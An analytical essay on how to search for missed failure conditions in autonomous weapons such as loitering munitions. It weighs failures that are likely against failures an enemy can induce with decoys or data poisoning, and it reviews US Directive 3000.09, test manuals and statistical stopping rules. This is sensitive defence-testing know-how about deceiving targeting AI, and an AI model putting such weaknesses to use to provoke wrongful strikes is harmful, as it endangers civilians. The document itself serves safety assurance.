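# Searching for undiscovered failures in autonomous weapons: likely conditions or conditions an adversary can create

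## What it means for a failure to be likely or reachable

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines it as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Loitering munitions, one type, are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area, search for a target and dive onto it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts Israel's Harpy, which attacked radar emitters from the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous. It also describes the V2U, a munition Russia deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update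 the directive within 90 days.

Under the directive, a weapon fails when it loses intended functionality or cannot perform as designed. The most serious result is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys, and unanticipated battlefield situations together as possible causes of failure.

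The definition can mix these causes because the damage is the same whichever one applies, but the difference matters a good deal to test planners. The weather and the calendar determine how often a weapon faces low sun, but an enemy can put out decoys as often as it likes. A test team with a fixed budget has to decide which kind of failure to look for first. The directive asks for confidence that weapons will work against adaptive adversaries, meaning enemies who watch how a weapon behaves and change their tactics to exploit it.

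### Why testing leaves pockets behind

The scenario space of a weapon is the set of all combinations of conditions in which a force could use it, including weather, terrain, targets, enemy actions and the state of the weapon's sensors. If only ten conditions mattered and each had ten settings, there would be ten billion scenarios, and a simulator that ran one per second would need more than 300 years to get through them. Real conditions vary continuously, so the true number is larger. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testing every combination of parameters is also infeasible for self-driving cars.

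Testers therefore try only a sample of the possible inputs. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, state that only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe the usual ways to learn more from a small sample. Testers group inputs that they expect to produce the same behaviour and try one from each group, concentrate on the edges between groups, or cover the interactions among a few parameters at a time. These methods all assume that the input space has enough structure for a sample to represent the whole. If a team treats "wet road, clear sky" as one group and tests it only at noon, it will miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is five degrees above the horizon.

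A failure region is a connected part of the scenario space in which the weapon fails, and a missed pocket is a failure region that testing has not found. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead defines a failure region as the set of failing inputs that some change to the program repairs exactly. It defines the region by a repair because engineers can fix one observed failure in many ways, so there is no unique "fault" behind it. The two definitions will often describe the same pocket. Where they differ, the repair-based definition is a useful warning that a fix for the failure seen in the test may leave part of the pocket in place.

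### Likelihood

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. More exactly, it is a probability distribution over the scenario space. Write S for that space, s for a single scenario and Q(s) for the expected share of uses in which s occurs, so that the values of Q add up to 1. Write F for all the failure regions taken together. The likelihood-based risk is then the profile's probability summed over the failure regions:

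L = Σ Q(s), over all s in F

This is the failure probability that Frankl and colleagues use. For conditions that vary continuously, Zhao and colleagues replace the sum with an integral. If the regions do not overlap, L is the sum of their separate probabilities, Q(F₁) + Q(F₂) + …, and each term is the operational likelihood of that region. This likelihood does not depend on the region's share of the scenario space, so a large region adds nothing to L if its conditions never occur, and a small region on a common approach route may account for most of L.

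The formula also leaves out severity. Frankl and colleagues weigh a bug only by how often it causes failures, and suggest applying the analysis separately to failures of similar severity when consequences differ.

The profile is an estimate, and often a rough one. The same authors say that a point-by-point profile is far too detailed to obtain in many applications, and that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort. The profile also goes out of date, and Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as examples for cars. The density ratio P(s)/Q(s) measures the error for a scenario s, where P(s) is how often the scenario occurs in actual use and Q(s) is the profile's estimate. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was right, and a ratio of 50 means the scenario occurs fifty times as often as estimated.

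A weapon's adversary has an interest in making that ratio large where the weapon fails. Arguments for testing by likelihood mostly leave the adversary out. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue for searching for failures in the high-probability parts of the profile, but only for disturbances from the natural environment. They explain in a footnote that attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

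### Reachability

An enemy can change which scenarios occur, to an extent that depends on what it knows, what it has and what it is willing to spend. A threat model, T, is a set of assumptions about these three things. Let Act(T) be the set of actions available to an enemy that fits T, including doing nothing. Each action a produces a distribution of scenarios, Qₐ, and doing nothing leaves the profile Q unchanged.

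The reachable set R(T) contains all the scenarios that such an enemy can bring about. In symbols, s belongs to R(T) if some action in Act(T) makes Qₐ(s) greater than Q(s). A failure region has adversarial reachability if some action raises the probability of the region as a whole. Adversarial risk is the highest failure probability that the enemy can cause by any action open to it:

H(T) = max Qₐ(F), over all a in Act(T)

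Since the enemy can always do nothing, H(T) is never lower than L.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) draws the same contrast in a slightly different form. It defines ordinary risk as the probability of meeting a situation that a design handles badly. The adversary can replace each situation with any in a given set, and adversarial risk is the probability that the set contains at least one that the design handles badly. If the set contains only the original situation, the two risks are equal. This adversary chooses after seeing the situation, so the definition fits an enemy who can check the weather before setting out decoys. An enemy who has to commit a day ahead can do less damage, and testers need to include that limit in the threat model.

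*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares definitions of adversarial risk that differ in the class of adversaries they consider and the budget they allow, so a figure for adversarial risk means little unless the threat model is given with it.

Much of the formal work concerns image classifiers, and it usually limits how much the adversary may alter the image. That limit is a poor measure of what an enemy in the field can do, because a dummy tank changes the image greatly but may still be cheap. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to the military problem. They use the adversary's access to the model and computing budget to determine which attacks are possible, and they count damage only when an attack both succeeds and escapes detection.

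*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes expected risk, which is an average, from worst-case risk, and points out that a model with low expected risk can still perform arbitrarily badly on a particular input. But planning for the worst case anywhere in the space does not help rank the pockets of failure, because the weapon fails in all of them and they look equally bad. The reachable set shows which of these failures an enemy can exploit.

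### Three pockets

Suppose the testers of a loitering munition have missed three pockets, meaning sets of conditions under which the weapon always fails. A failure in any of them has the same consequence, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle.

Pocket A needs low sun on wet ground, which occurs in 1 sortie in 1,000 and which nobody can induce. Pocket B needs a particular cheap arrangement of decoys, which arises by chance in 1 sortie in 1,000,000. But an enemy who knows of it tries it on 30% of sorties and succeeds in 80% of those tries. Pocket C needs three independent faults at once, which happens in 1 sortie in 10,000,000 and which nobody can induce.

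| Missed pocket | Chance per sortie without enemy action | Can an enemy induce it? | Expected failures in 1,000 sorties, enemy unaware of B | Expected failures in 1,000 sorties, enemy aware of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: low sun on wet ground | 1 in 1,000 | No | 1 | 1 |
| B: cheap decoy arrangement | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | 0.001 | 240 |
| C: three independent faults | 1 in 10,000,000 | No | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

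The figure of 240 is 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80. Pocket A accounts for about 99.9% of L, so it dominates a ranking by likelihood, and a team that fixed only A could report a thousandfold improvement. Only pocket B matters when the pockets are ranked by reachability. If 30% is the most that the enemy's stock of decoys allows, B alone contributes 0.24 per sortie to the adversarial risk. Pocket C matters under neither ranking, so effort spent on it is wasted.

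Once the enemy knows of pocket B, its density ratio is 0.24 divided by 0.000001, or 240,000. Ordinary estimation error does not produce ratios of that size. The weapon and terrain are the same in both columns, but the enemy's knowledge differs, which is why a threat model has to cover knowledge as well as equipment. The enemy discovery probability is the chance that the enemy finds a given missed pocket during the weapon's service life. The table shows only the two extremes, an enemy who never finds pocket B and one who knows of it from the first sortie.

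Real pockets will be harder to classify. An enemy cannot control when the sun is low, but it can choose to move its vehicles at dusk after rain, which would make pocket A partly reachable. The example assumes that the enemy does not do this.

### Drawing tests from the profile or aiming them

Testers can look for these pockets in two ways, which Frankl and colleagues call operational testing and debug testing. In operational testing, testers draw scenarios at random from the profile and see whether any cause failures. In debug testing, they ignore the profile and test conditions where they suspect a fault.

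A pocket's failure rate, q, is the probability that one scenario drawn from the profile hits it. Its detection rate, d, is the probability that one aimed test hits it. If a weapon has a single pocket, and testers notice every failure and repair it completely, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ⁿ after n tests from the profile and q(1 − d)ⁿ after n aimed tests. Aimed testing is therefore better exactly when d is greater than q. If aimed tests cost more, they must raise the chance of a hit proportionally more than they raise the price.

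A thousand tests drawn from the profile would find pocket A with a probability of about 63%, pocket B with 0.1% and pocket C with 0.01%. Suppose a tester who suspects decoys tries different arrangements of them, and one arrangement in fifty falls inside pocket B. A hundred such tests would find the pocket with a probability of about 87%. Repairing it would lower L by only one in a million, so the campaign would achieve almost nothing as measured by delivered reliability, the standard that Frankl and colleagues adopt. But against an enemy who knew of the pocket, the repair would prevent 240 failures in 1,000 sorties.

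The usual argument against aimed testing is that it finds faults nobody will ever meet. Zhao and colleagues cite E. N. Adams's study of large IBM systems as finding that over 60% of the bugs were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Their earlier paper, from 2021, also cites Adams but puts the share at about one third. With either figure, the argument is good for software that has no adversary, and it justifies ignoring pocket C. It would also justify ignoring pocket B, which looks just as rare until someone sets out decoys.

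Aimed testing also does not always find more failures than operational testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a failure region within one class of scenarios, and compare tests spread evenly over n classes with tests drawn from the operational profile. The even spread does better if the class makes up much less than 1/n of real use, and worse if it makes up much more. Operational testing will almost never hit very rare failure regions, so there is little choice but to use aimed testing, which at least has some chance of finding them. Frankl and colleagues warn, however, that aimed testing may find no failures, or only failures too rare to be worth fixing, and that it gives no technically defensible estimate of the resulting reliability.

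Klemenc and Trittenbach point out that random sampling underestimates the risk from an efficient adversary, who searches for weaknesses with every means available. A valid estimate of this risk has to simulate that search, with attacks that match the adversary's resources and capabilities. Methods from civilian industry do not yet provide such estimates for weapons. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, find that engineers have proven many of the relevant techniques in cars, factories and energy systems, and call for validating them under adversarial conditions.

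Anyone testing such a weapon has to decide which pockets to look for, without knowing in advance where they lie or whether an enemy will find them first. Testers also need a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which they end the search and report a result. A run of tests without a failure can put a statistical limit on L while leaving H(T) unconstrained.

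## What official testing rules ask for

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the policy for testing autonomous weapons, and a 2024 manual gives procedures for the later stages of that testing. Both contain requirements about the conditions a weapon will probably meet and about what an enemy might do, sometimes in the same sentence. Neither document ranks one kind of requirement above the other, so a test team has to work out from the wording how much evidence it needs for each.

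### The adversary clause in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's first version of the directive, issued in November 2012, required testing, training and doctrine that "will ensure" weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The version reissued in January 2023 instead requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" of that result, and it describes the adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

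The phrase about environments concerns likelihood and the phrase about adversaries concerns reachability, so testers have been required to test for both since 2012. But the 2012 wording did not limit what the enemy could do. An adaptive enemy with enough money, time and inside knowledge could create almost any physically possible scenario, so the reachable set R(T) would cover most of the scenario space, which is more than any team could test. The words added in 2023 shrink this set by restricting Act(T), the actions available to the enemy, to practicable ones. An action is not practicable if the enemy cannot afford it or lacks the equipment or access for it. Building a full-size replica town to confuse one munition would presumably be excluded, but setting out a few dummy vehicles would remain.

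"Realistic" is harder to apply. It could mean that a countermeasure would work outside a laboratory, or that an enemy is likely to try it. Under the second reading, likelihood matters again, because testers would have to forecast enemy behaviour before deciding what to test. An enemy could set up pocket B, the cheap decoy arrangement in the earlier example, at any time in a war. But if no intelligence report had ever described such an arrangement, a planner who took "realistic" to mean "likely" could leave it out. The word "adaptive" is evidence against that reading, since adaptive enemies try things they have not tried before. The new words probably limit the means testers should assume an enemy has, but not how inventively it might use them. The directive does not settle which reading is correct, and it does not specify the enemy's budget or what the enemy is assumed to know.

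The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" in the 2023 directive removes a guarantee that no programme could have given by testing only a sample of scenarios. A sample can support a claim such as 95% confidence that L, the failure probability under the operational profile, is below 1 in 1,000, and the 2023 wording allows such a claim. It is much less clear what would count as sufficient confidence about H(T), the highest failure probability an enemy can cause, and the directive has no separate standard for it.

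Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense. If so, the department may have had a limited enemy in mind all along. However, the directive's section on testing still uses the 2012 wording, including "to ensure" and "against adaptive adversaries," and doesn't mention countermeasures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, combines the two versions. It describes tests that "ensure" performance, but only against realistic and practicable countermeasures.

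Other parts of the 2023 directive describe the enemy in other words again, and each wording implies a different amount of testing.

| Part of the 2023 directive | Words for the enemy's behaviour | What testers would have to cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General policy | "realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Actions within the enemy's means |
| Section on testing | "adaptive adversaries" | No stated limit |
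| Senior review of new weapons | "possible adversary actions" | Anything an enemy could do, to a standard that depends on the consequences |
| Rule on re-approving modified weapons | "expected adversarial countermeasures" | Actions that planners forecast |

Three senior officials review whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development, and a slightly different three review whether forces may field it. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, mainly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, but the testing rules still apply to them. A loitering munition that searches for vehicles would need both approvals. The reviewers must verify that its tests include possible adversary actions, to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Testers must therefore search harder for failures with more severe consequences,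 whether the weather or an enemy causes them.

The rule on modified weapons comes closest to requiring a threat model. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures it is expected to face differ substantially from those considered in the earlier approval. Officials can apply this rule only if somebody wrote down the expected countermeasures for that approval. The rule does not cover an unmodified munition that meets a decoy tactic nobody expected. In that case, the directive relies on the service that owns the weapon, which must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests.

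Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 version also provides for pockets that testing will miss. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. For a pocket that an enemy can exploit, this may be more useful than another round of tests. If engineers noticed the pattern behind pocket B and fixed it after 50 sorties, the 240 failures in the earlier example would fall to about 12. That depends on somebody recognising the failures, which is hard when a munition destroys itself and the evidence.

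### Representative data and compulsory attacks

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) applies to systems that use AI and to autonomous systems with or without AI. Operational tests examine whether a system works for its users in field-like conditions. Live fire tests examine whether it survives attack and how well it destroys its targets. Most of the manual's requirements about likelihood concern operational tests, but its firmest requirement about enemies concerns live fire tests.

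For operational tests, the manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune the weapon to pass. Testers build this set from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and the data must be "operationally representative". This is close to drawing tests from an operational profile. Planning scenarios normally include an enemy, so decoys and jamming may well appear in the data. However, the enemy's actions in a written scenario are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the weapon's behaviour. The set must also contain some examples unlike anything in the training data and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

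Testers then have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual gives two example measures. The first compares the test data with the training data to see how diverse the tests are. The second compares the test data with the operational environment and checks whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the data. If the test images included low sun and wet ground but never together, the second measure would reveal that the conditions of pocket A were missing. It would probably not reveal that pocket B was missing, because data that matched the peacetime environment perfectly would almost never contain that decoy arrangement. A test could therefore score very well for adequacy and still omit pocket B, the only pocket that matters once the enemy knows of it.

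The manual also names combinatorial testing, which works through the possible interactions of the input parameters, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software random and unexpected inputs. Either could reveal a decoy problem by chance, but neither takes into account how often a condition occurs or whether an enemy can produce it. Testers must include simulation in the test strategy and can use it for conditions that are "infrequent and dangerous".

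Live fire tests must include what the manual calls counter-AI techniques, as well as data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. These attacks change different parts of the problem:

- Evasion means deceiving the system so that it gives a wrong result. A decoy or a misleading paint scheme would count, and this is the attack that moves a weapon into an existing failure region.
- Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test the system. It can create failure regions that did not exist before.
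- Interrogation means querying the system to learn how it responds, and extraction means retrieving information from data. They add to what the enemy knows, and so make it more likely that the enemy will discover a missed pocket.

Manual 5000.101 makes testing under adversarial attack optional when the AI model is evaluated by itself, listing it among things that testing "may include", but compulsory in live fire testing. It refers testers to a companion, Manual 5000.99, for general procedures on survivability and lethality, but does not itself specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be or how much they should know about the weapon. A team could meet the requirement with one afternoon of crude evasion attempts or a year of expert ones, and the two would support very different conclusions about H(T).

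Test plans also have to identify and prioritise cases in which the environment may push a system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning. Planners can rank these cases by how likely they are or by whether an adversary can create them, and the manual leaves that choice to each programme's assessment of risk to the mission and the user. A planner who scored risk from a profile with no adaptive enemy would set different priorities from one who started with the enemy's options, and both could say they had followed the manual.

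The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The most detailed requirements therefore don't apply to the systems whose failure conditions may be hardest to guess. A munition that learned its search tactics by flying millions of simulated missions would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, but its testers would have no compulsory list of attacks from this manual.

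Cyber testing separates the two kinds of search more clearly. Directive 3000.09 refers testers to the Pentagon's 2020 instruction on test and evaluation, Instruction 5000.89, which pairs a cooperative assessment with an adversarial one. In the cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the system's owners to find and describe its vulnerabilities. In the adversarial one, a team imitating a real threat attacks a unit that is using the system, and testers record the effect on the unit's mission. Manual 5000.101 does not set out a similar pair of assessments for physical deception of a weapon's sensors, although the same division of work would suit it. Testers with full access to the weapon could search for decoy arrangements that confuse it, and then a separate team, limited to an enemy's budget and not told what the testers found, could try to exploit it.

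### The 2026 memorandum and the new directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires AI systems for national security to be reliable and robust. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, "under given conditions", while a robust one maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

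Reliability in this sense fits the likelihood approach well. Once testers have fixed the conditions and how often each occurs, they can estimate reliability as 1 − L. Robustness would also cover many situations that an enemy might create, but its definition does not mention an enemy and applies equally to the three simultaneous faults of pocket C. Testers guided only by robustness would have a larger space to search and no order in which to search it. The definition also does not specify what level of performance the system must maintain.

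A different passage of the memorandum does mention adversaries, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Read literally, this would forbid any failure that an enemy could cause, which is stricter than either version of Directive 3000.09. The passage appears in a discussion of contracts and unapproved changes to systems, so it probably has more to do with suppliers switching off their software than with decoys. Still, an official could cite it to insist on testing against deception.

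The White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews to follow. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so it is unknown whether the adversary clause will survive, or in what form. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Some or all of those methods may remain classified.

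Congress may set the clause's wording in law before the Pentagon revises it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The quoted passage does not limit testing to realistic and practicable countermeasures, so it resembles the 2012 wording more than the 2023 policy. The same office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. With a wider legal duty and a third of the money, testers would have to choose between likely failures and those an adversary can create even more often than they do now. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses,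 which testers could use to learn how far actual use had drifted from the profile.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the new command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building unmanned systems rapidly and at scale. Larger numbers give an enemy more chances to watch the weapons operate and to recover crashed ones, so the enemy is more likely to discover any failures that testing has missed.

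### When the enemy wants the accident

A week after the White House memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned revision. He pointed out that if an autonomous weapon killed an ally's civilians, the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in that country (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, and how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He asked for answers by 26 June.

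His question exposes a gap in the wording of the adversary clause. A countermeasure ordinarily protects the side that uses it, for example by drawing a munition away from a tank, but an enemy who lures the munition onto an ally's convoy may not be protecting anything. The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to include this, because it lists enemy "countermeasures or actions", but a test team that considered only ways of defeating the weapon would miss it. The team would also need to ask what an enemy could gain from making the weapon hit each kind of wrong target. An elaborate deception might be worth the effort to an enemy if it could close an air base, even if it would not be worthwhile just to save one vehicle.

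If the enemy needs only one incident, the average number of failures per sortie is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose an enemy can induce a particular wrong strike on 1% of sorties. Over 100 independent sorties, the chance of at least one such strike is about 63%. A ranking by expected failures might place that failure well below one that wastes a tenth of all munitions on empty ground, even though the wrong strike could do far more political damage.

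### Legal review and normal use

Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary bases this determination on the weapon's normal or expected use. A state does not have to foresee every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

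A reviewer could take "normal use" to mean the most likely conditions in a weapon's operational profile. The weapon would then pass if it reliably told military vehicles from civilian ones in the conditions where commanders plan to use it. Commanders, who must take precautions in each attack, would be responsible for dealing with enemy deception.

There is a good case for including foreseeable deception in the review. The exemption for misuse concerns misuse by the weapon's own user, not an enemy's use of decoys. Normal use of a weapon also includes use against people who are trying to defeat it. The next article of the same protocol permits ruses and gives camouflage and decoys as examples, so a reviewer who assumed an enemy without decoys would be ignoring lawful and familiar methods.

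Any weapon, and any soldier, can be fooled into attacking the wrong thing, so a rule against weapons that can be deceived would prohibit all of them. The word "foreseeable" helps limit which deceptions count, somewhat as "practicable" limits what the directive requires. A lawyer could reasonably ask whether cheap and well-known forms of deception would make the weapon strike civilians so often that commanders could no longer direct it at military targets. For less obvious deceptions, the lawyer depends on what the testers find. If nobody has looked for pocket B, it will not be in the file, and the lawyer can approve the weapon in good faith.

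### No stated end to the search

Neither version of Directive 3000.09 contains a stopping rule, nor do the procedures in Manual 5000.101 or the White House memorandum. The closest equivalent is the 2023 directive's definition of minimising failure, which is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This definition rules out a weapon that is safe because it never attacks anything, and it allows some risk to remain, but it doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

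The directive does make a senior official, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A stopping rule for L could combine such a threshold with a required level of confidence; the next section covers the resulting numbers. A rule for H(T) would also need to specify the enemy and how much effort testers spend attacking the weapon on that enemy's behalf. Individual test plans may contain such figures, but outsiders can rarely check, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

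The rules are more definite about resuming testing. Under Manual 5000.101, a programme manager must set criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding, and the test strategy must identify measures to re-evaluate as the threat changes. A sensible criterion would be the first sign that an enemy is behaving differently around the weapon. By then, however, the enemy may already have found conditions in which the weapon fails, and the testers would still have to find them.

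## When testers may stop if failures are weighted by likelihood

Civilian certifiers have also left testers to decide when to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a security company whose automated testing tool helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how much testing was enough nor how much risk could remain, so individual researchers relied on their experience. Testers can replace that judgement with a statistical estimate, but only if they accept that a failure matters in proportion to how often it will occur in use.

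### Judging a test by the reliability it delivers

The weights come from Musa's operational profile. In 1998 Frankl and colleagues argued that a test campaign should be judged by the failure probability that remains after engineers have repaired everything it revealed, rather than by the number of faults found. They call this remaining probability delivered reliability.

In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of uses. One large failure region accounts for 1%, and five small ones account for 0.1% each. The target is a failure probability of 1% or less, so testers must find either the large region or all five small ones. If they choose six tests at random according to expected use, they have a 9% chance of finding any failure and a 6% chance of reaching the target. If they instead aim one test at each suspected region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting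 the large one, their chance of finding a failure rises to 97%, but their chance of reaching the target falls to 4%.

The better method can change as testing continues. Another of their examples has one large failure region that aimed tests find easily and 19 small ones that they almost never find. After 400 tests, aimed testing leaves an expected failure probability of 0.23%, against 0.25% for tests drawn from the profile. After 10,000 tests, the figures are 0.19% and 0.07%. A team could therefore benefit from starting with aimed tests and switching to the profile later, but the best time to switch depends on which regions remain, which the team does not know.

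### The failure-free bound

Suppose that a weapon's failure probability under the profile, L, equals p. Each test drawn independently from the profile passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If L is higher than p, a clean run is even less likely. Once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, a weapon with a failure probability of p or more would produce a clean run at most 1 time in 20. Testers who see a clean run can then reject any failure probability above p at 95% confidence. Solving for n gives:

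n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p

Testers need 2,995 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 4,603 to be 99% confident. If planners tolerate only one unintended engagement in 100,000 sorties, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, and they would have to run nearly all of them in a simulator.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists several assumptions the bound depends on, taken from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use and be independent, and testers must be able to recognise every failure. Nuclear engineers can come close to meeting the last two because a reactor's protection system resets after each shutdown, and the right response to a simulated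 accident is always to shut the reactor down.

Weapons testers will find it difficult to run independent tests and to recognize failures. Thirty flights over one range on one afternoon share the same weather and terrain, so they provide much less evidence than thirty flights in independently sampled conditions. If a munition hits the correct vehicle because it locked onto the shadow beside it, testers will probably record a pass.

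### What a failure does to the remaining test

The bound covers only a run without failures. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) worked out what should happen after a failure. One of them had taken part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection software. The utility had offered to show the regulator, at 99% confidence, that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Everyone agreed that engineers would have to fix any fault the test revealed, but it was still unclear how long the next test should be.

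One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This disregards the software's earlier failures as well as its earlier successes, so a team that repeats the test often enough will eventually pass it, even if its repairs achieve nothing. A weapon that fails on 1 sortie in 500, twice the permitted rate, would complete 2,995 tests without a failure about once in 400 attempts.

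Littlewood and Wright instead use Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a distribution of belief about the failure probability and revise it after each result. They start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Under their first rule, testing ends when the testers are 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and under their second, when the testers are 99% sure that the next 46 uses will all succeed. Littlewood and Wright chose 46 so that both rules require the same number of tests if nothing fails.

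| Failures so far | Total tests needed, first rule | Total tests needed, second rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first rule, a failure on the first test means that 6,634 more must pass, and a failure on test 1,000 means 5,635 more. But a failure on test 4,602 means only 2,033 more, so the system faces an easier test after failing than it did before. The second rule never has this effect, and requires another 4,627 passes even after a failure on test 4,602. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly for this reason and partly because users care about how a system will perform over a period of service.

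The second approach also gives the chance that the next m uses all succeed after n clean tests. Under the same assumption of initial ignorance, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A weapon that has passed 2,995 tests without a failure therefore has a 75% chance of completing the next 1,000 sorties without one. A commander might expect a higher chance if told only that the weapon had met a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

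Neither rule treats the repair as having made failure less likely, since nobody knows how much of the failure probability the removed fault accounted for. The rules also don't account for a repair that introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright admit that this makes them less conservative than they should be. This omission matters more for a weapon that recognises targets with a trained model, because retraining the model to fix one error can change its behaviour in scenarios it used to handle well. A cautious team would discard the passes from before the retraining but still count the failures.

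### Estimating what no test has shown

Tests that all pass can still differ in what the weapon did. Testers can sort the outcomes into kinds, for example by the sequence of search, tracking and attack steps that the munition went through. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

U = f₁/n

Here n is the number of tests, f₁ is the number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once, and U is the estimated probability that the next test will produce a kind nobody has seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the method through Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher. If any one of the n tests had come last, its outcome would have been new only if no other test had produced the same kind. This is true of f₁ of the n tests, so U is f₁/n.

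Suppose 1,000 simulated sorties produce 40 kinds of outcome, six of which occur only once, and no failures. The estimated chance that the next sortie produces a new kind of outcome is then 6/1,000, or 0.6%. Since a failure would be a new kind of outcome, Böhme treats this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next test fails. But it is only an estimate, with no stated confidence. If every kind had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though 1,000 tests cannot rule out a new kind of outcome.

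In this example the failure-free bound is tighter, at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Good–Turing estimation is more useful for deciding whether further testing is worth the cost. Böhme gives a formula for this, in which f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The number of unseen kinds is roughly f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂), which here is 36/6 = 6. After m more tests, the chance of something new should fall to:

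U(n + m) = (f₁/n) × [n f₀ / (n f₀ + f₁)]^(m + 1)

Another 1,000 tests would bring the estimate down to about 0.22%, and about 1,800 would bring it below 0.1%. A manager can weigh these reductions against the price of simulator time.

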